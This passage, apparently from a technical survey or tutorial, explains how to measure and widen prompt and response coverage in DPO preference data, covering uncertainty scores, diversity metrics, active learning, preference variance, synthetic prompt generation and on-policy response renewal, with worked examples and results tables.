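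Whether this matters in practice depends on the data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used embeddings, vectors from a network that places similar texts close together. Embedding the prompt along with each response predicted judges' choices no better than embedding the response alone. They suggest this is because responses often repeat the prompt's important details.

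### From directions to an uncertainty score

The next step is to add up the directions of all the labelled pairs:

$$V = \gamma I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$$

Each outer product $z_i z_i^\top$ is a $d \times d$ table of the products of every two entries in $z_i$. The sum is large in directions along which many pairs differ. The first term, a small positive number $\gamma$ times the identity matrix, makes $V$ invertible even if no pair differs along some direction.

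The matrix comes from the curvature of the DPO loss. If the loss rises steeply as $\theta$ moves in some direction, the data determine $\theta$ well in that direction. Kveton and colleagues show that the curvature is a sum of the same outer products, each multiplied by $\beta^2\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. A pair with $\mu = 0.5$ therefore gets about five times the weight of a pair with $\mu = 0.95$. The simpler $V$ omits this weight, so computing it requires no labels or trained policy.

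A new pair $z$ then receives the score

$$s(z) = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$$

The reason for this formula is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If $\hat\theta$ is the learned weight vector and $\theta^*$ the true one, the error in the predicted log-odds for the pair is, apart from the factor β,

$$|z^\top(\hat\theta - \theta^*)| \;\le\; \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top V (\hat\theta - \theta^*)}$$

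The second factor is the same for every pair, and theorems bound its size with high probability. The first factor is the score, which shows where the error could be large. It measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more labels can reduce. It does not measure whether judges would agree on the pair.

For an example with two features, suppose that 99 pairs of notes to the neighbour differ by one unit in politeness and in nothing else, and one pair differs by one unit in whether the note contains a threat. With $\gamma = 1$, the first entry on the diagonal of $V$ is 1 + 99 and the second is 1 + 1:

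| Data | $V$ | Score, politeness pair | Score, threat pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 politeness pairs, 1 threat pair | diag(100, 2) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| One more threat pair | diag(100, 3) | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| One more politeness pair instead | diag(101, 2) | 0.10 | 0.71 |

One more label in the rare direction lowers the score there by almost a fifth, while one more in the common direction changes almost nothing. The determinant of $V$ gives the same ranking, rising from 200 to 300 with the extra threat pair and to 202 with the extra politeness pair. Kveton and colleagues choose the pairs that most increase the logarithm of this determinant, and they prove that this is equivalent to choosing the pairs with the highest score.

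The matrix also shows when features vary together, which counting them one at a time would miss. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one note is both more polite and longer than the other, by one unit on each feature. A new pair that differs only in politeness scores 0.71, even though politeness varied in all 100 pairs, because the data cannot show whether the judges liked politeness or length. A new pair that differs in both features, like the original 100, scores 0.10.

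The same formula works with other features. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the gradients of the model being trained. If each prompt-response pair has its own feature, the score reduces to counting how often each pair has occurred.

### The choice of features and target

To measure a whole dataset rather than score one pair, a developer needs a collection of pairs that represents the intended use, and can then average their scores or look for the highest. If 95% of those pairs differ in politeness and 5% in threats, the dataset in the table has an average score of 0.13. If the split is even, the same dataset has an average score of 0.40.

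Bai and colleagues instead measure how well the data cover a policy by averaging the features of its responses and then scoring the average. This is convenient in proofs, but features that vary in opposite directions can cancel in the average and hide a gap in coverage.

The guarantee that Kveton and colleagues prove has a similar limit. It concerns the largest error over the pairs in the pool the algorithm selects from, and it assumes that this pool is diverse enough. If the pool contains no questions about fever, the model can remain unreliable on them even when the guarantee holds.

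The choice of features matters even more. If the feature vector has no entry for threats, two notes that differ only in a threat have $z = 0$ and a score of 0, which looks like complete certainty about a comparison the features cannot represent. The same could happen with correct and incorrect answers in mathematics. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

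General-purpose measures have this weakness too. The Python tool *emb-diversity* (2026) offers 22 ways to calculate diversity from embeddings, since none is standard. According to its documentation, the embedding model determines which aspect of the data they measure. Su, Wegmann and colleagues confirmed this in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026). When they used an embedding model trained to represent writing style, the measures could not track how varied the topics were.

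### Simpler checks

Most developers start with simpler statistics, the simplest being a count of topics or languages. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a language model sort the prompts of open DPO datasets into 12 categories. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2–6% across the datasets. Language counts can be more lopsided. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, non-English comparisons make up none of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 1% of PRISM (a dataset about values) and 66% of their own dataset, Community Alignment.

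Such counts reveal obvious gaps, but percentages can be misleading. Mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO dataset and 17% of the much larger TuluDPO, yet two base models scored higher on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks when trained on TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the absolute number of examples, and perhaps their quality, matters more than the share. Category counts also don't capture differences between prompts in the same category.

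Clustering does not require naming categories in advance. The developer embeds the prompts, groups them with a standard algorithm, and calculates the entropy of the shares $p_k$ in each cluster, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. Four equal clusters give 1.39, and shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17. A related measure, facility location, is based on how close each item in a larger pool is to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. Both measures depend on the pool. If it has no prompts in Swahili, their absence from the dataset does not lower the score. High entropy is also not always desirable, since an even spread over clusters may differ greatly from what users ask.

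Near-duplicates inflate the apparent size of a dataset. TuluDPO, for example, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so Djuhera and colleagues removed duplicates when they combined the two. Repeated pairs also distort the uncertainty score. If a file contains the same pair and verdict 99 times, $V$ grows as though they were 99 independent judgments. Removing exact copies is easy, but for near-copies the developer must choose a similarity threshold, and two prompts that differ by one word may need opposite answers.

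All of these checks can be run on prompts alone, so developers learn little from them about response coverage. To measure that, they can check how much the responses to one prompt differ. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared the embeddings of the two responses in each pair and found many more pairs with similar responses in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Responses can differ a good deal in wording and still express the same values, so it is also useful to check for specific content. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 models and used a judge model to identify the values expressed. On average, only 15% of the sets of four contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised economic and physical security. Sampling with more randomness did not reliably help.

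Movva and colleagues identify how the responses in a preference dataset differ without choosing the features in advance. They train a small network to represent the difference between two response embeddings with a few of 32 features, and a language model then names the features. In PRISM, responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers. In Community Alignment, they differ more in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues. A developer can learn this before paying for any labels. However, the named features capture only part of what drives the judges' choices, which they predict with 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance.

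The last and most direct check is to set aside labelled pairs for each topic, language or type of request, and measure how often the trained model ranks them correctly. Poor accuracy on one slice can reveal a gap that the overall average hides. This check requires labels and a trained model, and it works only for slices that somebody thought to create. Estimates from small slices are also noisy. With 100 pairs and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points.

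### Do these measurements predict training results?

A measure of diversity should at least rank datasets correctly when their diversity is known. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how different the topics were. The average distance between two items, the most popular measure, did worse than several others. Graph entropy did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 to the true order. A log-determinant measure, related to the determinant of $V$, ranked simulated data perfectly by how different the groups were, but its correlation fell to 0.24 on real sentences. Results for individual measures also depended on the embedding model.

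Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, went further by training models. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each dataset, and compared 11 existing diversity measures with the models' scores on two chat benchmarks. They repeated this with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets. The table shows the correlations for some of these measures and for NovelSum, which they designed.

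| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Total pairwise distance (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum gives most weight to an example's distance from its nearest neighbours, and increases distances in dense regions, where similar texts may still contain different information. The true density of the data is impractical to compute, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from the distances to the ten nearest neighbours. The measure is sensitive to its settings, and doubling the influence of density lowers the Llama correlation from 0.97 to 0.76.

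The results for facility location show that a good correlation on one model may be a poor guide to another. Total pairwise distance has a different problem, which is that it can miss repetition. For Llama, datasets with only 100 distinct examples, repeated to make 10,000, had the same average distance as random samples from the full source but produced far worse models. The experiment also used ordinary fine-tuning on single answers, so the correlations may not carry over to DPO, where the contrast between two responses matters.

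Shen and colleagues used preference data to train reward models rather than policies. Larger datasets improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, but often didn't improve scores on RewardBench, a broader test, and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, led to higher RewardBench scores than training on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Selecting pairs with dissimilar responses often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

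Djuhera and colleagues built a DPO dataset by filtering five existing ones for well-written prompts and for preferred responses that a separate reward model also scored higher. Llama trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs scored slightly higher on average than Llama trained on the larger TuluDPO (54.2 to 54.0), but did worse on code, the harder mathematics benchmark and following precise instructions. A category count suggested that the mix of tasks was a reason. By their breakdown for this comparison, requests for information had fallen from 49% in TuluDPO to 29%, and reasoning tasks from 19% to 6%. They added 17,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, and then 3,000 more on information and reasoning. The average rose to 56.0, with gains in all three weak areas. The count helped to find the problem, but the dataset also grew by 20,000 pairs, so the improvement may not be due to the change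 in proportions alone.

The cleanest evidence concerns the spread of responses. Zhang and colleagues used DPO and other methods to train models towards each of four kinds of values, varying only the candidate responses and keeping the PRISM prompts and judge model the same. When the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance. When one model wrote all the candidates for a prompt together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. The same instruction had raised the share of candidate sets containing a traditional response from 15% to 60%, so a measurement made before training did indicate what the model could learn, helped by the researchers knowing which values to look for.

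Coverage measures don't account for response quality or label accuracy. Swapping the winner and the loser changes $z$ to $-z$ but leaves $V$ unchanged. This omission matters because Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of their five datasets. Improving both responses by the same amount in every feature leaves even $z$ unchanged. Yet Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO produced better models when they raised the quality of the preferred responses while keeping the gap to the rejected ones constant.

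## Choosing and widening the set of prompts

Developers often take their prompts from an existing preference dataset, as Xu and colleagues did, and put their effort into responses and labels. This fixes the prompt coverage before anyone has thought about it. It does less harm if preferences learned on one kind of request carry over to others.

### How far preference training carries

*TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust version of DPO, treats a change in prompts as a separate problem from a change in the group of people or their preferences. Prompts can change when a model moves into a new domain, time passes or users develop new habits. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured the effect of changing domain. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and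 trained models on questions to engineers and tested them on questions about cooking. They started with models that had no fine-tuning, and used the training domain for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

The table shows how often a judge model preferred Llama-3.1-8B's output to a reference answer from the same domain, before any fine-tuning and after both fine-tuning stages, the second of which was DPO.

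| | Reddit (trained) | News | Engineering (trained) | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.0% | 16.0% | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| After | 85.2% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| Gain | 40.2 | 22.3 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Karouzos and colleagues report the gap between the two domains after training, which understates the difference in how much each improved. The model began 7 points better at cooking than at engineering and ended 2 points worse, and almost all of the gain stayed in engineering. The final news score also overstates the effect of DPO, because supervised fine-tuning on Reddit had already brought it to 36.1%. The Reddit comparisons added about 2 points on news, against 26 on Reddit.

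The loss function affects this result. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, reached 51.1% on news from the same starting point and scored slightly lower than DPO on Reddit. Results from a second model, OLMo-3-7B, provide little evidence about transfer in summarisation, because DPO on Reddit did not improve even its Reddit summaries.

Unlabelled material from the new domain helped a great deal. When the supervised stage included news summaries as well as Reddit ones, the model scored 57.3% on news before preference training and 68.5% after DPO on the same Reddit comparisons. A model that already writes competent news summaries can apparently make more use of preferences learned elsewhere. This fits Im and Li's proof that implicit rewards have more difficulty with new responses than with new prompts.

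Karouzos and colleagues also made preference pairs for the new domain without a judge. A larger model answered each prompt, and they marked its answer as preferred and the dataset's reference answer as rejected. Fine-tuning on the larger model's answers and then running DPO on these pairs reached 78.5% on news. Fine-tuning alone reached 83.4%, so the benefit came from imitating a better model rather than from the comparisons. The test also favours this method, because it compares the model's output with the kind of reference summary that the training pairs mark as worse. Along with the gain, the models' repeated answers to the same prompt became more alike.

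### More prompts or more responses?

A developer who can afford $n$ labelled pairs may spread them over $m$ prompts, with $k$ pairs for each, so that $n = mk$. Survey statisticians know this problem well. If the aim is to estimate an average over prompts, such as how much judges value politeness, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

The first term reflects how much the true answer differs from prompt to prompt, and the second reflects how much the verdicts differ between pairs for the same prompt. With $n$ fixed, the second term does not change, and only more prompts can reduce the first. If both variances are 1 and the budget is 10,000 pairs, one pair for each of 10,000 prompts gives a variance of 0.0002. Ten pairs for each of 1,000 prompts give 0.0011, more than five times as much. DPO estimates far more than one average, but new prompts are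 still the better choice for the same reason, as long as they cost no more than new responses.

*Tulu 3* (2024), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that DPO improved on several benchmarks as the number of distinct prompts grew. The developers then enlarged the UltraFeedback dataset without adding prompts. It has four responses to each of its 64,000 prompts, which allows six pairs per prompt, and they used these to build versions with 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. Models trained on the largest version scored about as well on average as those trained on the original, but scores on mathematics, reading and chat benchmarks fell slightly as prompts were repeated more often.

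This tests the effect of extra pairs more than of extra responses, because each prompt gained at most two responses that the smaller dataset had not used. Under the Bradley-Terry model, four responses have only three independent differences in reward, since the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Half of the six pairs are therefore redundant, except that they help average out noise in the labels.

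*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the responses themselves. It compared two responses per prompt with four, using a generalisation of DPO that can learn from several scored responses at once. Moving from two to four changed the win rate over the starting model from 69.1% to 70.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters, a difference within the margin of error, and from 78.7% to 77.1% for one with 70 billion. These averages might still miss the value of a rare response, such as the threat to the neighbour's dog, that would appear only in a larger sample.

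### Familiar prompts, new prompts and matching

Developers who have run out of prompts can reuse those from supervised fine-tuning. These prompts can still teach the model something, because supervised fine-tuning showed it only one answer to each, without a worse one for comparison. *Tulu 3* compared 100,000 reused prompts with unseen prompts from the same sources, and the unseen prompts did slightly better. The opposite was true of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, where adding only prompts the model had seen gave a better average than adding both kinds. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model leaves out 83,000 unseen WildChat prompts, while the one for the 70-billion-parameter model includes them. The 14 mixtures listed in *Tulu 3* all averaged between 60.5 and 62.3, so the choice was not critical.

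In iterative training, developers must decide again each round which prompts to use. Sun and colleagues used 120,000 prompts in the first round and 100,000 new ones in the second. In the third, they mixed 50,000 new prompts with 50,000 from the first. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat the model it started from 68%, 76% and 83% of the time after the first, second and third rounds. The new prompts may account for only part of this improvement, because each round also used new responses from the improved model and no comparison run kept the prompts fixed.

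Sun and colleagues tested whether prompts should resemble actual use by training one model on real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and another on synthetic prompts. The same model wrote both sets of responses. A large reward model supplied the labels and also judged the final test, which removes the usual mismatch between what a model is trained to do and how a benchmark is scored.

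| Training prompts | Win rate, LMSYS test prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

Training on prompts from the same source as the test prompts added about 3 points. On AlpacaEval, which matched neither training set, the synthetic prompts did at least as well as the real ones. MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show any difference. Real prompts are therefore not better for every purpose, but a developer who knows what users will ask should collect prompts like theirs.

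Prompts aimed at one skill have had mixed results. *Tulu 3* used synthetic prompts for following precise instructions, for mathematics and for code. The instruction prompts raised both the score for that skill and the overall average, while the mathematics and code prompts raised neither their target scores nor the average. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which varied one ingredient of a preference dataset at a time, tested prompts that included earlier turns of a conversation. These raised scores on the second question of each MT-Bench dialogue by 0.7 points but had little effect elsewhere.

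### Seeking out unfamiliar prompts

Suppose a developer has a large pool of prompts, each with several pairs of responses, and can pay for only some of the labels. One approach is to label the pairs on which a preference model is most uncertain. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) measures this uncertainty with an ensemble of $K$ models:

$$\hat{U}(x,y_1,y_2) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

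Here $p_k$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the first response winning, and $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of a verdict with that probability. If one model predicts 0.1 and another 0.9, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the score is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. If both models predict 0.5, the score is zero, because the formula measures epistemic uncertainty, which shows up as disagreement between models, and not the uncertainty of a verdict that all the models consider a toss-up.

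The trouble is that labels usually arrive in batches, and the model cannot update until a batch is complete. If the ensemble disagrees about one threatening note, it will disagree about others too, and a batch can fill up with near-copies. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, address this with a method called BAL-PM. It picks the pair with the highest value of

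$$\hat{U}(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\Big[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

The weight β is unrelated to the β in DPO. The part in square brackets depends only on the prompt, which the method represents by $d$ internal values from the language model. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all available prompts, labelled or not (this $k$ is a setting of the method), so it is large in sparse regions. $n(x)$ is the number of labelled prompts within a distance of $D(x)/2$ from the prompt, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt therefore loses value as the developer labels others close to it. Choosing prompts by the bracketed term approximately maximises the entropy of the labelled prompts, which is similar to the cluster entropy described earlier but finer-grained.

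In practice the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings and the distances $D(x)$ once.
2. Train the ensemble on the labels collected so far. Its members are small networks on top of a frozen language model, which keeps this cheap.
3. Score the pool, take the best pair, and update the counts $n(x)$. Repeat until the batch is full.
4. Collect the labels and return to step 2.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on existing human labels for summaries of Reddit posts, using a training set of 92,858 pairs covering roughly 14,000 prompts. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out labels equally well. On news summaries, which were not in the pool, it needed about 68% fewer. BALD alone did no better than random selection on Reddit, and only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct. The reduction on Reddit stayed near 32% when the underlying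 language model grew from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion and 140 billion.

The larger saving on news is encouraging because it suggests that preferences learned from a wider set of Reddit prompts generalize better. But the pool has six or seven pairs for each prompt, so random selection often repeats prompts. Some of the advantage may come simply from avoiding these repeats. A developer could do that by drawing one random pair per prompt, but the main comparison doesn't include this baseline. Melo and colleagues also leave training a policy from the preference model to future work.

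### Preference variance

BAL-PM values a prompt for being unlike the others. Another approach values it for how much its responses differ in quality. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, let the model write $n$ responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model $r_\phi$, and calculate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}[x] = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\Big(\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_i) - r_\phi(x,y_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

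Each term measures how far the predicted preference for a pair is from ½. The average prediction is always ½, because every pair appears in both orders, and the variance cannot exceed 0.25. If the friendly note, the curt note and the threat have rewards of 2, 1 and −2, the preference variance is 0.16. Three answers to "Are you an AI assistant?" with rewards of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 give a variance of 0.001. Selecting prompts by preference variance would keep the prompt for the note and drop the question, whose answers are all about equally good.

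Guo and colleagues motivate this with an upper limit on the size of the DPO gradient for one prompt:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \rVert \le C(x,\theta)\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

$C$ depends on β, the length of the responses and the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights. The note's variance is about 130 times the question's, but because the limit scales with the cube root of the variance, the note's limit is only about 5 times as high if $C$ is the same.

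A bigger difficulty is that the variance in this formula uses the policy's own implicit rewards, which are all zero at the start of DPO. Taken literally, the formula would then allow no gradient on any prompt, although real labels do produce one. A second formula uses the external reward model and adds error terms to the variance. One of them is twice the largest disagreement between the implicit and external rewards, which begins at 4 for the three notes and is much larger than a variance of 0.16. The case for preference variance therefore depends on the experiments.

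In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. They generated five responses per prompt to calculate the variance, and formed each training pair from the responses the reward model scored highest and lowest. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
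|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The order is the same in every row, but the benefit over random prompts ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points. The benefit is larger for Chatbot Arena, which consists of real conversations and may contain more prompts that are not worth labelling.

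Preference variance also beat the simpler rule of picking prompts with the largest reward gap between any two responses. A plausible reason is that the logistic function flattens out for large gaps, so one outlier with a very low score cannot dominate the result. Guo and colleagues say the advantage widens with their smallest and least reliable reward model, but their figures do not support this. The lead on the HH-RLHF prompts was 0.4 points with the largest reward model, 2.1 with the middle one and 1.1 with the smallest.

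Guo and colleagues got their most striking result with UltraFeedback's original labels. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-adjusted win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the whole dataset. They call these labels human, but GPT-4 produced them. They also did not train on a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing high-variance prompts and how much from training on fewer prompts.

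### Low variance can also win

He and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. For each prompt, they collected responses from five different models, had a judge model score them from 0 to 9, and calculated the variance of the scores. Training on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 produced better models than training on prompts with a variance above 3, by up to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. Even after they had improved the labels and the choice of pairs, using only low-variance prompts raised the average over five benchmarks from 44.6 to 45.7.

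Guo and colleagues measured the variance in scores among responses from the model they were about to train, so a high variance means that this model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. He and colleagues measured it among responses from different models, some much weaker than others. Scores of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3 have a variance of 5.4, but may show only that two of the models could not do the task. A capable model may learn little from a pair that contrasts a good answer with an obvious failure.

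Response quality probably confounds the effect of low variance as well. If every model scores 8 or 9 on a prompt, the variance is low and all the responses are good. Separately, He and colleagues found that pairs with a high-scoring preferred response worked far better than pairs with a low-scoring one, even when the margins were similar. So low variance might help partly because it selects prompts with good answers. Until someone varies the spread of the responses while holding quality constant, a developer should measure variance on the model in training and not assume that the rule applies to a mixed pool.

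### Making new prompts from old ones

All of these methods choose from prompts that already exist. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, let a language model write more. Their method, eva, describes training as a game between a "creator" that makes prompts and a "solver" that answers them. Ideally, the creator would look for prompts with high regret, meaning that the solver's answers fall far short of the best possible ones. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so with DPO the method uses the gap between the best and worst of several sampled responses:

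$$\mathrm{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$$

After a round of DPO, the creator draws old prompts with probability proportional to this number. The three notes to the neighbour give a gap of 4 and the question about being an AI gives 0.2, so the creator would be 20 times as likely to draw the request for a note. It uses a language model to rewrite the drawn prompts, making them more demanding or moving them to a related subject. For example, the rewritten request might say that the neighbour's dog barks because it is ill. The solver answers the new prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and DPO trains on the best and worst.

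Ye and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and used 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round. The table shows Arena-Hard results for different versions of the second round.

| Prompts in the second round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% |
| Old prompts, drawn by reward gap, not rewritten | 55.3% |
| Rewritten, starting prompts drawn by variance of reward | 54.8% |
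| Rewritten, starting prompts drawn uniformly | 57.5% |
| Rewritten, starting prompts drawn by reward gap | 60.1% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% |

Rewritten prompts did about as well as new human ones, and both did better than a second pass over old prompts. This agrees with the *Tulu 3* finding that distinct prompts matter more than extra pairs. Three other training methods did better with rewritten prompts than with new human ones, by 1 to 6 points. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 differed little, at 55.0% after the first round, 55.4% with rewritten prompts and 55.7% with new human ones.

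The evidence for choosing prompts by reward gap is weaker. Sampling the starting prompts uniformly lowered the win rate by only 2.6 points, and with 500 test prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. Choosing by reward variance did worse than uniform sampling here, while in Guo and colleagues' experiments preference variance did better than the reward gap. A wide spread of rewards raises all of these scores, so it seems unlikely that one is generally a good way to choose prompts and another generally a bad one.

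For the method to work, difficult starting prompts must lead to difficult new ones. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia et al., 2025) found that they do, at least in mathematics and logic. When a small model was uncertain about the starting questions, it also tended to do badly on the questions that a larger model derived from them. This work used supervised fine-tuning, so it supports the link between the difficulty of old and new prompts but not the later effect on DPO.

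### Prompts that mislead the selection

Any score that rewards novelty can also reward nonsense. A line of random characters has few close neighbours in the embedding space, so BAL-PM may rate it as a valuable addition. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that better language models will place nonsense in one region of that space, where further examples would soon stop counting as novel. Developers can already use a simple filter to remove text that is not a request. Preference variance offers a further check, since it will be near zero if a model gives the same reply to gibberish every time. An unusual prompt in good English is harder to deal with, because its distance from other prompts does not show whether it comes from a neglected group of users or is something nobody will ever ask.

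Preference variance is low when all the responses to a prompt are equally good, as intended, but also when they are equally bad. If a model recommends the same wrong dose of medicine every time someone asks about a child's fever, its answers will have nearly equal rewards and the prompt will look useless. Guo and colleagues' measure cannot detect this kind of gap because it uses only the model's own responses. The reward gap in eva has the same problem. Before dropping a prompt with low variance, a developer can also check the average reward or add a response from another model.

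Generated prompts tend to drift in topic and complexity. In eva, the new prompts shifted towards mathematics and coding, and a judge model's average complexity rating rose from 2.9 out of 5 for the original prompts to 4.0 after three rounds. Ye and colleagues regard this as a useful curriculum, and the model did improve at those subjects. But the drift is a risk for prompt coverage, because a dataset can grow every round while the share of simple requests, such as for a note or some advice, shrinks. The version of eva that generates prompts continuously mixes equal numbers of new and original prompts until the original ones run out, which should slow the drift. Developers can also compare the topics and clusters of the new prompts with those of real requests before each round.

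Responses to harder prompts are also harder to judge. The *Tulu 3* developers generated more than 66,000 extra preference pairs for prompts with precise constraints, such as a required format. They then used a program to check whether each preferred response met its constraint, and only about 26,000 did. In the rest, either no candidate met the constraint or the judge chose one that didn't over one that did. Kessler and colleagues likewise found that language models could score answers erratically on unusual tasks.

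A noisy judge mislabels such prompts and also makes them look attractive. Suppose five responses to a difficult proof are equally good, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected gap between the highest and lowest score is then about 1.2. The creator in eva would be about six times as likely to draw this prompt as the question about being an AI, although there is nothing to learn from its labels. Rewriting the prompt to make it harder would probably increase the errors. Ye and colleagues kept their reward model fixed, but they note that it may need further training as the prompts move away from those it was trained on. A program is a safer judge when it can check the answer, as with format constraints or arithmetic. For other prompts, a developer can score the same responses twice and discard the prompts on which the order changes.

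## Generating responses and renewing them each round

For a fixed set of prompts, response coverage depends on where the responses come from and when they are generated. Suppose the third possible note to the neighbour offers to pay for a dog trainer instead of making a threat, and judges like it best. The reference policy generates this offer 1% of the time, so about 20 of its first 1,000 pairs compare it with another note. Training on these pairs might raise the offer's probability to 20%. The next 1,000 pairs would then contain about 320 such comparisons, with the same prompt and labelling effort.

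Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. They argue that it explains why on-policy DPO works well even when the training objective does not reward exploration.

### How the error shrinks

In their model, a policy is a set of weights on fixed features. Its error $r$ is the distance between its weights and those of the target policy, which is the exact solution of the RLHF objective. The starting policy has an error of at most $R$. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant, in the feature-based sense described earlier, of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. If a policy with error $r_k$ writes the responses for $n$ labelled pairs, then with high probability the next policy's error satisfies

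$$r_{k+1}^2 \le \kappa\,\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ collects factors that hardly change from round to round. A smaller error lowers $C$, and a lower $C$ makes the next batch more informative.

For example, suppose $\kappa$ is 1, $R$ is 5, and $C(r) = 10^{0.8r}$, which is 10,000 at the start and 1 at the target. Each round adds 10,000 pairs.

| Pairs labelled | Coverage constant of the latest policy | Error, responses renewed | Error, all responses from the starting policy |
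|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 1.05 | 0.025 | 0.71 |

The first batch is worth the same either way. The second is worth far more if the updated policy writes it.

The theorem also holds for less steep curves. It assumes, roughly, that the square root of $C$ is a convex function of $r$, so halving the error at least roughly halves that square root while $C$ is large. The next error is proportional to the square root, so each round shrinks the error by at least a constant factor. This continues until $C$ is close to 1. The batch size then limits how small the error can get, because each update uses only the latest batch. The first batch must also exceed a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, below which the theorem does not guarantee any progress. Even with on-policy sampling, a developer who starts from a poor policy therefore needs a larger first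 batch for the guarantee to apply.

### Comparing the number of pairs

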